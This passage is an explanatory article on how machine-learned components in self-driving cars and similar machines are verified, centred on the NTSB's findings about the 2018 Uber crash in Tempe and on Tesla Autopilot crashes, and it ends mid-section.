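# Failures of self-driving vehicles, drones and medical robots, and what they showed about verifying machine-learned components

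## Learned components in physical machines and what it means to verify them

A cyber-physical system is a machine whose software senses the physical world and acts on it, such as a car, a drone or a surgical robot. Many now contain a learned component, a part of the software whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing as explicit rules. Some of these machines have killed or injured people. The best-known victim is Elaine Herzberg, who was killed by a prototype Uber car in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. According to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, the car's software tracked her until the crash but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian.

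Researchers often cite such accidents to argue for verification, which means showing by proof, systematic analysis or testing that a system meets a precise requirement. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2020), for example, cites the Uber crash as a warning against assuming that a system stays safe after small modifications. Whether an accident supports the argument depends on where the fault lay, which may be in the learned component, the ordinary software around it, the human supervision or the company's procedures. A verification gap is a property that mattered in an incident but that nobody had adequately specified, checked or monitored beforehand. It can arise in any of these places.

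### One cycle of a self-driving car

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) when a pedestrian steps off the kerb some way ahead. If the car's software repeats its cycle ten times a second, the car moves two metres during each cycle.

The cycle begins with sensing. Cameras record images, radar measures the distance and closing speed of objects, and lidar times the reflections of laser pulses to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. The Uber car combined all three, according to the San Diego public broadcaster KPBS (2019). The next step is object detection, which is done by a neural network. This is in effect a very large formula with millions of adjustable numbers. It draws boxes around objects in the images and point cloud, and gives each box a label such as "pedestrian" and usually a confidence score. Developers nearly always use a learned component for this step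 because nobody has managed to write rules that reliably find people in images.

Tracking joins the boxes from successive cycles into one moving object and estimates its speed and heading. This is often hand-written statistical code that weighs each new measurement against the position expected from the object's earlier motion. Path prediction then estimates where the pedestrian will be over the next few seconds. Developers can write rules for this (a person on a crosswalk keeps walking) or train a network on recorded traffic, and many systems mix the two.

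In the planning stage, the software scores possible manoeuvres for collision risk, legality and comfort, and selects one. For a long time planners were mostly hand-written, but learned parts have become more common. Control, the last stage, converts the chosen manoeuvre into steering angles and brake pressure, usually through hand-written code based on well-understood mathematics. Engineers call this process a closed loop because the car's movement changes the scene that its sensors record next.

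Some developers replace most of the chain with one network. Fulton and colleagues describe this approach, called end-to-end learning, in which a trained policy maps sensor readings directly to steering and braking. An engineer investigating a crash may then have no intermediate label or predicted path to inspect.

When the stages are separate, an error in one is passed to the next, so even a faultless planner will drive at a pedestrian the detector missed. In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) give the example of the rule "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away". To check that a system follows it, an engineer has to reason about how the system perceives a pedestrian, what it decides, and how it carries out that decision. Leahy and colleagues think verification may be feasible at any one of these levels but much harder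 across them.

Drones run a similar loop but rely more on satellite positioning and motion sensors. Surgical robots mostly do not, because in common designs the surgeon's hand movements drive the instruments. Any learned component in these robots is more likely to interpret images.

### Why a trained network has no line-by-line specification

A specification states precisely what a system must or must not do. A reviewer can check hand-written code against it. If the system must brake whenever the gap ahead is shorter than the stopping distance, some line of the program compares those two quantities, and the reviewer can see whether it does so correctly.

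A detection network has no such line. Its developers collect images in which people have marked the pedestrians, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's numbers until its outputs mostly match the marks. Nobody writes down what a pedestrian looks like. The examples take the place of a definition, and they don't specify the right output for a scene unlike any of them. No single number inside the network corresponds to a requirement that a reviewer could check it against.

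In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) asked what the specification would be for a module that distinguishes humans from other objects. The *VERIFAI* toolkit paper (2019) describes writing a formal specification for perception components in general as "extremely difficult, if not impossible".

Engineers can still check narrower properties, such as robustness, which means that tiny changes to an image do not change the label the network gives it. A robust network can still be wrong, since one that labelled every image "empty road" would be perfectly robust. Fulton and colleagues object that robustness is only one of the properties that matter, and they list others that concern time, such as object permanence, which means that a pedestrian seen in one frame still exists in the next.

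Seshia and colleagues proposed specifying the behaviour of the whole car instead of the learned component. An engineer can write an exact requirement, such as "keep a minimum distance from any object while moving", without mentioning the component. The *VERIFAI* toolkit follows the same strategy. The difficulty is then modelling the surroundings, because a claim about the whole car needs a model of everything the car may meet. Seshia and colleagues concede that in rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to list the relevant variables, and that a model loose enough to allow for any behaviour will produce too many false alarms to be useful.

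### The form of a verification claim

A verification claim about such a machine has a standard form: for every starting situation in set X, under environment model E, the closed-loop system satisfies property P. E describes how the world behaves, including the machine's own physics, and P is the specification. In formal verification, the branch that relies on mathematical proof, a tool checks models of the system and its environment against the property and answers yes or no. A "no" usually comes with a counterexample, a sequence of events that ends in a violation.

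Fulton and colleagues give the textbook case of a car approaching a stop sign. The car is at position x with speed v, the sign is at position m, and the car brakes with deceleration b. The car needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop.

- X contains every state in which the stopping distance fits into the remaining distance, that is, v²/(2b) ≤ m − x.
- E consists of the equations of motion, a maximum acceleration A, and a longest interval ε between two control decisions.
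- P is that the car never passes the sign: x ≤ m at all times.

The controller may always brake. It may accelerate only if 2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv), which means the car could speed up for one full interval and still stop before passing the sign. This rule is enough to prove that the car never passes the sign, because the car starts in a state from which it can stop in time, and both braking and accelerating under the condition keep it in such a state.

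A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared stops in 25 metres. If A is 2 metres per second squared and the controller makes a decision every tenth of a second, it may accelerate only while at least 27.5 metres remain. The theorem is sound, but the car can still fail in three ways.

If X is wrong, the car meets a situation the proof doesn't cover. For example, if a parked lorry hides the sign until the car is 20 metres away, the car stops five metres past the sign.

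If E is wrong, the proof does not apply to the real car. For example, if rain halves the braking deceleration, the stopping distance becomes 50 metres, and a car that starts to brake 25 metres before the sign passes it at about 50 km/h. E also includes the less obvious assumption that the software has the sign's true position. Fulton and colleagues stress that a real car must extract this position from camera or lidar data. If the vision network places the sign ten metres too far down the road, the controller will work as proved but stop the car ten metres past the real sign. Learned perception often enters a proof as an assumption about accuracy that the proof does not test.

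If P is wrong, the system can satisfy it and still do harm. The property "never pass the sign" doesn't mention people, so a car that hits someone crossing ten metres before the sign still satisfies it. A car that stops and never moves again also satisfies it.

Validation means showing that the specification captures what real use requires. A faulty P is a failure of validation, even if verification has succeeded. Leahy and colleagues deliberately leave validation out of their survey, which suggests that the two fields have grown separately. The distinction matters for the accidents because a proof against the wrong property would not have helped.

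Formal proof is still useful. Fulton and colleagues cite proofs about models of adaptive cruise control, the European train control system and aircraft collision avoidance. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel that its developers checked mathematically against a formal specification. But a robot's designers know its surroundings only in part, whereas engineers know how the machine running a kernel behaves. The same paper suggests verifying that a robot acts correctly given the information it has, which is easier, but the car with the misplaced stop sign would pass that check.

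### Testing, monitoring and the operational design domain

Testing means running the system in a finite number of situations and checking the results. Its great advantage is that it needs no model of the network's inner workings, but it covers only the situations the testers tried, and catching rare accidents takes an enormous number of tests. Leahy and colleagues give a sample requirement of fewer than one accident per million hours on major highways in daylight. If accidents happen at random at a constant rate, a developer needs about three million accident-free hours to claim this with 95% confidence. A thousand cars driving ten hours a day would need 300 days to cover those hours. A large operator could manage that, but Fulton and colleagues point out that a purely statistical approach requires complete recertification after even a slight modification, and developers change their software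 far more often than once a year.

Simulation makes tests cheap and harmless. It also brings back the problem of E, because a simulator is itself a model of the world.

A runtime monitor is software that watches a deployed system and triggers a warning or a fallback when a stated condition fails. It can use the inequality in the stop-sign example as its condition and block any acceleration that would violate it. Fulton and colleagues want monitors to check the modelling assumptions as well, so that the car would detect that its brakes were weaker than the equations assume. Leahy and colleagues use the same example to point out that the monitor can detect weak brakes but cannot by itself choose between braking earlier, driving only in easier conditions and stopping altogether. Someone has to design and verify that response too. For a self-driving car, the response should end in a minimal risk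 condition, which is a stable state, usually a stop, for when the vehicle cannot or should not continue.

The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is designed to work. It is the industry's practical counterpart to X and parts of E. A maker may limit a feature to mapped motorways in dry weather, and any safety claim then applies only under those conditions. Verifiers need to check separately whether the software can detect that the car has left the domain, and what happens if it cannot.

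### The levels of driving automation

The engineering society SAE International sorts driving features into six levels. The table combines the level names from SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) with the plainer descriptions that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) gives drivers.

| Level | SAE's name | What the system does | What the human does |
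|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Warns or intervenes for a moment at most | Drives and watches the road |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Drives and watches the road |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | Drives and watches the road |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Does the whole driving task within its domain | Takes over on request |
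| 4 | High driving automation | Does the whole driving task within its domain | Rides as a passenger |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Does the whole driving task on all roads and in all conditions | Rides as a passenger |

An SAE level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can operate at several levels. The level describes the role that the designers assigned rather than what people do. A driver who stops watching the road under Level 2 driver assistance is still the driver in SAE's scheme. People who supervise a system that usually works tend to stop watching it, which investigators call automation complacency.

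The term "automated driving system" refers to systems at Levels 3 to 5, including prototypes being tested with a human operator on board, such as the Uber car. Automatic emergency braking is outside the scheme because it acts only for a moment.

The manufacturer becomes liable at Level 3, according to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), and this is one reason carmakers have retreated from that level. BMW is dropping its Level 3 feature from the 7 Series this year, and S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to drop its feature from two models. Private cars with hands-free steering therefore mostly remain at Level 2, where the human driver is the safeguard, while driverless taxis operate at Level 4.

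### Who makes findings, and of what kind

The NTSB investigates transport accidents and determines a probable cause, its formal finding of why an accident happened. It may add contributing factors, which are conditions that helped cause the accident or made it worse. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), its investigations do not determine liability or blame, and a separate statute keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. Companies whose products were involved can join an investigation as parties, and must then give the NTSB the findings of any internal review.

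NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation examines whether a vehicle model has a safety defect, which is a fault that poses an unreasonable risk and obliges the maker to recall and repair the vehicles. It looks for patterns across complaints and crashes, so it can press for a recall without establishing what caused any single death. According to its *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*, NHTSA aims to finish a preliminary evaluation within eight months and the fuller engineering analysis within 18 months.

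The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, collects adverse event reports. These reports state that a device was involved in harm or a malfunction, but do not prove that the device was the cause. Engineers a company hires after an accident can use the company's data to reconstruct the technical failure in detail, but only within the scope agreed with the company. Courts decide liability or guilt on the evidence the parties present, and a settlement usually leaves no finding. Because these bodies answer different questions, they can reach different conclusions about the same accident without any of them being wrong.

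### Which cases count

To be included below, a case must meet two conditions. The event must be documented in an official investigation, a regulator's file, a court record or reporting that names its evidence, and a learned component must be relevant to it in one of three ways. The account of each case states which way applies.

- **Confirmed**: the maker or an investigator has established that learned software was at work in the event. This does not mean that it was the cause.
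- **Alleged**: a lawsuit, a complaint or a news report attributes a role to learned software, and no independent finding has settled the matter.
- **Assumed but absent**: people often retell the event as a failure of artificial intelligence, although the evidence points to hand-written software, a faulty sensor or direct human control.

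## Incomplete specifications: the Uber crash in Tempe

A specification is incomplete when it has no adequate rule for a situation that the machine can be expected to meet. In a misclassification, by contrast, a component gives an object a label other than the one its developers wanted. For example, a detector might label a woman pushing a bicycle as a cyclist when the developers wanted "pedestrian", and better training may fix this. But even if the detector labels her correctly, the software may fail to predict that she will step in front of the car if the developers never provided for pedestrians who cross far from a crosswalk. The software would then be working as they intended, and training the detector on more images would not supply the missing rule.

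Safety engineers similarly distinguish gaps in a specification from limits on what the technology can do. Under ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, either can cause a hazard. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) illustrates the first with a cruise control whose specified following distance is too vague to keep the car safe, and the second with a radar whose range is too short. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), the standard treats such weaknesses separately from faults because they call for different remedies. The Uber car fits this scheme well, since its driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The edition in force dates from 2022, after the crash, so it can help describe what happened but is not a rule that Uber broke.

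### The last six seconds

At 9:58 p.m. on Sunday 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 was driving itself around an 11.2-mile test loop in Tempe. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted it with a prototype automated driving system, and one operator sat behind the wheel to supervise. The car was in the right-hand lane of North Mill Avenue, travelling at about the speed limit of 45 mph (72 km/h). Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left. The nearest crosswalk was 116 metres further up the road. The road was dry and had working streetlights.

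The NTSB reconstructed the software's output from the car's recorded data. The table condenses its timeline, with speeds converted to km/h.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Label | Predicted path | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | 72 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 72 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 72 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
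| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | 72 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 72 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | 70 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her on the right |
| 1.2 | 70 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency and suppresses braking |
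| 0.2 | 65 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 63 | – | – | The operator turns the wheel |

The label changed five times in the listed entries and several more times during the second or so when it alternated between "vehicle" and "other". It was never "pedestrian". The car slowed near the end for a right turn at the next junction, not in response to Herzberg. It had planned the turn 3.6 seconds before impact.

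Uber supplied this data. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the same investigation, the group that examined the automation included Uber's chief of staff for the project and a Volvo adviser. The investigators compared Uber's record of the car's motion with data from the Volvo's own control modules and found that they agreed. They had no second source for the labels, because Volvo's driver assistance was switched off and recorded nothing.

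### How the software turned a label into a path

The software predicted several possible paths for an object from the object's goal and tracking history, and updated them as new positions came in. The goal depended on the object's label and location. For example, an object labelled "vehicle" in a traffic lane normally received the goal of driving along that lane. The tracking history was the list of places where the software had already detected the object.

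Three rules undermined this method in Herzberg's case:

- **Reclassified objects lost their history.** When the label changed, the software no longer used the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It treated the object as new.
- **Objects labelled "other" had no goal.** The software assumed that they would stay where they were. It ignored them as obstacles unless they were already directly in the car's path.
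- **Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal.** The software might still predict that they would cross, on the basis of their measured speed and direction, but only if it had labelled them as pedestrians continuously.

The first two rules explain most of the timeline. Each time the label changed, the software lost the evidence that Herzberg was crossing the road and predicted that she would stand still. The only labels that lasted long enough to build up some history were "vehicle" and "bicycle". For those, the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane, parallel to the car, so neither prediction put her in the car's path.

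A rough calculation shows that the discarded history was enough to predict the collision while the car was still 74 metres away. When the radar first detected Herzberg, she was about 3 metres from the kerb of the central median. The NTSB places her at the edge of the left through lane 1.7 seconds later, about 6 metres from the kerb, judging by the lane widths it gives. She was therefore crossing at roughly 1.8 metres per second. Extending the line between those two positions at the same speed puts her about 13 metres from the kerb after another 3.9 seconds, close to the middle of the car's lane. The positions are approximate and real sensor data are noisier, but the estimate does not depend on whether she was a pedestrian, a cyclist or something unknown.

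Uber had good reason to expect people in the road. Its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalking pedestrians during tests, and it trained them on a closed course with motorised dummies that imitated such pedestrians. Its fleet had also driven this route about 50,000 times. Even so, the company had not given its software a goal for jaywalking pedestrians.

### The rules for emergency braking

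The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, when it located a bicycle fully in the car's lane and the plan to steer around it no longer worked. The car did not brake, because Uber had restricted how it could respond to emergencies.

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take more than 7 m/s² of deceleration or more than 5 m/s³ of jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes. The jerk limit meant that the car needed 1.4 seconds to go from no braking to its permitted maximum. The Tempe police calculated that the car could physically brake at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², on that road.

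In an emergency, the software withheld braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. Uber called this action suppression. The software did not alert the operator during the delay. Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the delay because the prototype might detect hazards that did not exist and make unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. This was a reasonable worry, since braking hard for a false detection can cause a crash.

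After the second had passed, the software checked whether braking within the two limits could still prevent the collision. If so, it braked up to the limits. If not, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It never braked hard to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

These rules worked badly together. By definition, braking within the limits would not prevent a collision in an emergency. One second later, a car travelling at 72 km/h is 20 metres closer to the obstacle. Braking within the limits cannot have become sufficient by then unless the obstacle has moved out of the way, or a new measurement or alternative path has changed the system's assessment. For a real obstacle that stayed in the lane, the rules therefore led almost inevitably to the alert and the gradual slowdown, which left the operator as the protection against a collision.

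The NTSB accepted that a short suppression might be technically reasonable in a system still under development. It objected to combining the suppression with the ban on braking to soften a crash, which left fewer layers of protection. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025), a study of what a remotely driven car should do when it loses its connection, uses ISO 21448 to classify a fallback that cannot safely handle foreseeable situations as an insufficiency of specification. Uber's design could be classified the same way, because its fallback was a human who had to notice the danger unaided, and an inattentive operator was foreseeable.

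### How much road the car needed

Whether earlier recognition would have helped depends on how far the car travelled while braking within its own limits from an assumed starting speed of 20 metres per second.

1. During the first 1.4 seconds, deceleration rises steadily from zero to 7 m/s². The car loses ½ × 5 × 1.4² = 4.9 m/s, which leaves 15.1 m/s. It covers 20 × 1.4 − (5 × 1.4³)/6 = 25.7 metres.
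2. The car then brakes at a constant 7 m/s² until it stops. This takes another 15.1²/(2 × 7) = 16.3 metres.

The total is 42 metres, a distance that the car covers in 2.1 seconds if it does not brake. Braking had to begin at least 2.1 seconds before the moment of impact for the car to stop short of her. (The NTSB also mentions 2.1 seconds, but that figure is the time the car would take to stop under full braking.)

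At 2.6 seconds before impact, when the software first labelled Herzberg a bicycle, the car was about 52 metres away. It could have stopped with 10 metres to spare without exceeding either limit, and so without triggering action suppression. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it was about 24 metres away, far too close to stop within the limits. The last chance to stop within them came between these two moments, while the software was predicting that she would travel along the next lane.

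The jerk limit added 13 metres to the stopping distance. A car that could brake at 7 m/s² immediately would stop in 29 metres, and one that could brake at the full 0.92 g immediately would stop in about 22 metres. With that braking, the car could in theory just have stopped even from 1.2 seconds away, although real brakes need a moment to reach full force.

In this simplified model, even if the car had braked only as hard as the limits allowed, starting 1.2 seconds before the crash, it would have hit the pedestrian at about 57 km/h instead of 72 km/h.

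The model holds the speed at 20 m/s (72 km/h) until braking begins, whereas the real car was already slowing for its turn and hit Herzberg at 63 km/h. Using the recorded speeds shortens the two distances to roughly 50 and 22 metres but does not change the comparison. The model also assumes a level, dry road, brakes that follow commands exactly, and computation that takes no time. It is too strict in requiring a complete stop, because a car that only slows down arrives later, and a person walking may have left its path by then.

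### The Volvo system that Uber switched off

The XC90 came from the factory with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both worked when a human drove the car, but Uber, using access Volvo had provided, had set them to switch off whenever its own system took control. The companies told the NTSB that Uber did this because its radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, so each system might misread the other's signals, and because the brake module had no way to prioritize one system over the other if both sent commands.

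Volvo simulated how its system would have responded in 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle, based on the video. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes came on 1.4 seconds before impact. With no reaction from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations because it slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h).

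Volvo had an obvious interest in a good result, and assuming perfect sensors is generous at night. The figures are also hard to reconcile with the limits the NTSB gives for the system, which responded to pedestrians at car speeds up to 43 mph and could reduce the car's speed by at most 28 mph. The car that hit Herzberg was travelling at about 44 mph. Physical tests give the claim some independent support. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove a standard 2017 XC90 at the speed of the Tempe car towards a dummy pushing a bicycle across a track. The car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that the Volvo system "might have prevented or at least mitigated" the crash.

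The simulation also shows a weakness in Uber's rule against braking to soften a crash. Volvo's system started braking only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency, but avoided most of the simulated collisions because it braked hard without first determining that it could stop in time.

### What the NTSB found and what Uber changed

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. Records from the content provider showed that her account was streaming a television show. She was looking down towards the phone for 34 per cent of the time that the car was moving on public roads. She looked down 6 seconds before the crash and looked up again about 1 second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds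 to notice Herzberg and start to respond. It considered the operator's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Prosecutors later charged her.

The NTSB found that Uber contributed to the crash through inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against their complacency. It traced all three to a poor safety culture. Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one in the autumn of 2017 and rarely reviewed video from the cameras facing the operators. It had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager. The NTSB also listed as contributing factors Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing.

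The NTSB did not name the software in the probable cause or the contributing factors. It addressed the software under the first of Uber's failings, finding that the company had not managed the risk of the software's known limitations, including its inability to classify Herzberg and predict her path. The board expected a prototype to make errors and judged Uber on how well it protected the public from them.

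Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh with a top speed of 25 mph. By then it had made several technical changes:

- The software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed.
- It could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk.
- It no longer suppressed braking in an emergency, and it braked hard even when this could only soften a collision.
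- Uber raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. If the limit of 7 m/s² stayed the same, this would cut the stopping distance in the model from 42 to 32 metres.
- Volvo's warning and emergency braking stayed on. Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on which system would have priority.

Uber also went back to two people in each car, installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds, and set up a safety department. The quick solution of the radar and brake conflicts suggests that they were practical obstacles, not fundamental ones. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed action suppression, but this covers only slow driving on one short loop, so the original worry could still be valid at 45 mph.

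At the NTSB's request, Uber also replayed the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. According to the company, the new version labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she would cross, and started to brake with more than 4 seconds left. The result is encouraging, but Uber ran the test itself. The new software also contained other changes, so the replay cannot show whether the improvement came from a better classifier or better rules.

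In letters sent in December 2019, the NTSB (2019) recommended procedural changes. It asked NHTSA to require safety self-assessments from companies that test self-driving cars on public roads, and to evaluate those assessments. It asked Arizona to require companies to submit an application explaining how they would manage the risks of crashes and inattentive operators. None of the recommendations set a technical requirement for perception or path prediction.

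### Whether the classifier or the rules failed

People have explained the software's part in the crash in several ways. Two months after the crash, *Enabling Pedestrian Safety using Computer Vision Techniques* (2018) treated it as a failure to detect Herzberg at all, and tested whether various detectors could find her in the dashboard video. The NTSB's data have since ruled out that explanation. The video was also a poor test, because investigators who visited the site at the same hour found visibility considerably better than it appeared on the recording.

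According to the NTSB's timeline, the first label came from the radar and all the others came from the lidar, so the recorded conflict was mostly between successive labels from one sensor. *Fast or Accurate?* (2022) instead attributes the crash largely to conflicting information from the sensors, which the car did not resolve in time. This is partly right, since the car lacked a sound way to act under uncertainty.

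According to the NTSB's later analysis, the system could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of jaywalking. That fits the rule for pedestrians away from crosswalks, which would have had no use if the software could never classify anyone there as a pedestrian. In another common account, the car could not recognise jaywalkers. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) quotes a version in which the software "had not been programmed to classify a jaywalker". An earlier NTSB passage encourages this reading by giving the absence of a crosswalk as the reason the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Why the classifier failed on Herzberg remains unexplained. The bicycle may have caused the error, but the NTSB did not establish this.

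*What's my role?* (Ryan et al., 2024), a study of responsibility for AI-based systems, connects the two failures. The classifier did not settle on a category, and each change erased the path information the system needed to foresee the collision.

If the classifier had been perfect and the rules unchanged, the software would have classified Herzberg as a pedestrian from the start. It would have assigned her no explicit goal, but the NTSB says it "might" have predicted her crossing from her measured movement. A better classifier alone might therefore have been enough. If the classifier had stayed the same but a new rule had kept her tracking history and given it enough weight, the software could have extrapolated her path under any label. The rough calculation above suggests that it could have done so about 4 seconds before impact, nearly twice as early as necessary. Keeping the history would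 not have been enough if the software had still assumed that anything labelled "vehicle" or "bicycle" follows its lane.

The rules therefore seem more to blame than the classifier. The classifier made errors that developers expect, and each time, the rules discarded information that the car already had. The rules worked only if labels stayed stable, and Uber had no adequate safeguard for when labels changed. But the classifier also contributed substantially to the failure, because it never identified the pedestrian correctly despite having more than five seconds and a lit road.

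This comparison treats the classifier as learned and the rules as hand-written, which is likely but unconfirmed. The NTSB says only that the development of automated driving relies on machine learning, and does not disclose which parts of Uber's software were trained on data. A classifier built in 2018 almost certainly contained a neural network. The best evidence about path prediction comes from Uber's engineers. Five months after the crash, Djuric, Radosavljevic and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Uncertainty-aware Short-term Motion Prediction of Traffic Actors for Autonomous Driving* that most deployed systems still predicted motion with engineered methods. One of these assigns each vehicle to a lane on the map and projects its path along that lane, which resembles how Uber's system predicted Herzberg's path. The engineers proposed a neural network instead and had tested it on board, but it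 predicted only the paths of vehicles, and they did not say what had been running in Tempe.

### Writing the missing requirement

A simple rule would have exposed the unstable labels. In *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) cite the Tempe crash and propose one: the software must assign a class to every new object within one second and keep that class until the object disappears. They point out that developers usually score image classifiers frame by frame, which hides changes of class. They argue that without a requirement, any behaviour is acceptable and nobody can test it.

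They developed a formal language that can express this kind of property and a program that checks recorded data against it. They show that the problem is ordinary. In a short sequence from KITTI, a public collection of driving data, a widely used type of detector labels a cyclist correctly in the first two frames and as a pedestrian in the third. A developer who finds the rule too strict can relax it, for example by requiring the correct class in at least four frames out of five.

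The strict rule would have required the software in the Tempe crash to settle on a label by 4.6 seconds before impact. The software broke the rule at 4.2 seconds, when it changed the label from "other" to "vehicle" with the car still some 80 metres away. The checker works on recordings, so it would not have stopped the car that night. But Uber had recordings from thousands of earlier drives, and such a check could have revealed unstable labels before anyone was hurt.

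The rule could still miss the error, because it applies to an object only while that object exists in the data, and Uber's software treated Herzberg as a new object whenever her label changed. If the recorded identity changed along with the label, the data would contain a series of short-lived objects, each with one constant class, and the checker would report no violation. To catch the error, engineers would have to match objects by position from one frame to the next, regardless of label. They would also need a separate requirement for the prediction stage, because a car that had labelled Herzberg a bicycle throughout would have satisfied the rule and could still have expected her to ride up the left lane.

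## Human supervision as the safeguard: Autopilot and BlueCruise

Uber depended on a paid operator to catch its prototype's errors, and she spent much of the trip looking at her phone. Level 2 driver assistance gives ordinary car owners a similar job. Tesla's version, Autopilot, combines cruise control that follows the traffic with a steering function called Autosteer. Ford's BlueCruise offers the same combination and, on mapped motorways, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel.

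Neither company claims that its software detects everything. The argument that such a system is safe has four premises:

- The car's perception system will miss some objects.
- A driver who is paying attention will notice the objects it misses.
- That driver will have enough time to brake or steer.
- The car can tell whether the driver is paying attention, and can restore attention when it lapses.

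If all four are true, a missed object need not lead to a crash. Most of the argument is about the driver, so testing the perception software alone cannot establish it.

### Williston, Mountain View and Delray Beach

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling on Autopilot at 74 mph (119 km/h) on a highway near Williston, Florida, when a lorry turned left across its path. Neither the car nor its driver braked. The car passed under the trailer, and the driver died. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip. In that time it detected the driver's force on the steering wheel for a total of 25 seconds, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026), its final report on two later Ford crashes.

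The NTSB found that the probable cause was the lorry driver's failure to give way, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It listed Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because the design let the car driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla warned against.

In the Mountain View crash, the car created the danger itself. On 23 March 2018, a Model X on Autopilot was following US Highway 101 in California. About six seconds before the crash, it began to steer left, out of its lane and into the paved wedge between the motorway and an exit ramp. With no vehicle in front of it any longer, it accelerated towards the speed the driver had set and hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph (114 km/h). The driver, who died, had been playing a game on his phone. Autopilot detected no hands on the wheel during the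 last six seconds.

The NTSB's probable cause had two parts. Autopilot had steered the car into the wedge because of the system's limitations, and the driver had not responded because he was distracted, probably by the game, and relied too heavily on the automation. Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver was a contributing factor.

The Delray Beach crash, on 1 March 2019, closely resembled the one at Williston. A Model 3 travelling at about 69 mph (111 km/h) went under the trailer of a lorry that was crossing a Florida highway, and the car's driver died. He had switched on Autopilot about ten seconds before the crash, and the system detected no force on the wheel for most of that time. The NTSB again cited the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention. Its list of contributing factors went further than before and included Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot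 to the conditions it was designed for, and NHTSA's failure to develop a method of verifying that carmakers had built in such limits.

The steering-wheel figures are only a rough measure of inattention. A driver can watch the road with a hand resting too lightly to register, or hold the wheel firmly while reading a message. The NTSB inferred inattention mainly from the drivers' failure to react to dangers in plain view.

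Tesla has said since 2016 that its cars use neural networks to interpret camera images, so the cars that crashed in Mountain View and Delray Beach are confirmed to have had a learned component. The older camera system in the Williston car likely had one too, but this is unconfirmed.

### Why the cars missed crossing lorries and stopped vehicles

Automotive radar measures how fast an object and the car are approaching each other along the line between them. If the car is travelling at 33 metres per second, a stopped vehicle ahead approaches at that speed, and so does every bridge, sign and barrier. A lorry crossing at a right angle approaches at nearly the same speed, because its own motion is sideways. The radars of the time also gave little information about height, so the side of a trailer was easy to confuse with an overhead sign. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said after the Williston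 crash that the radar ignored objects resembling overhead signs to avoid braking for signs.

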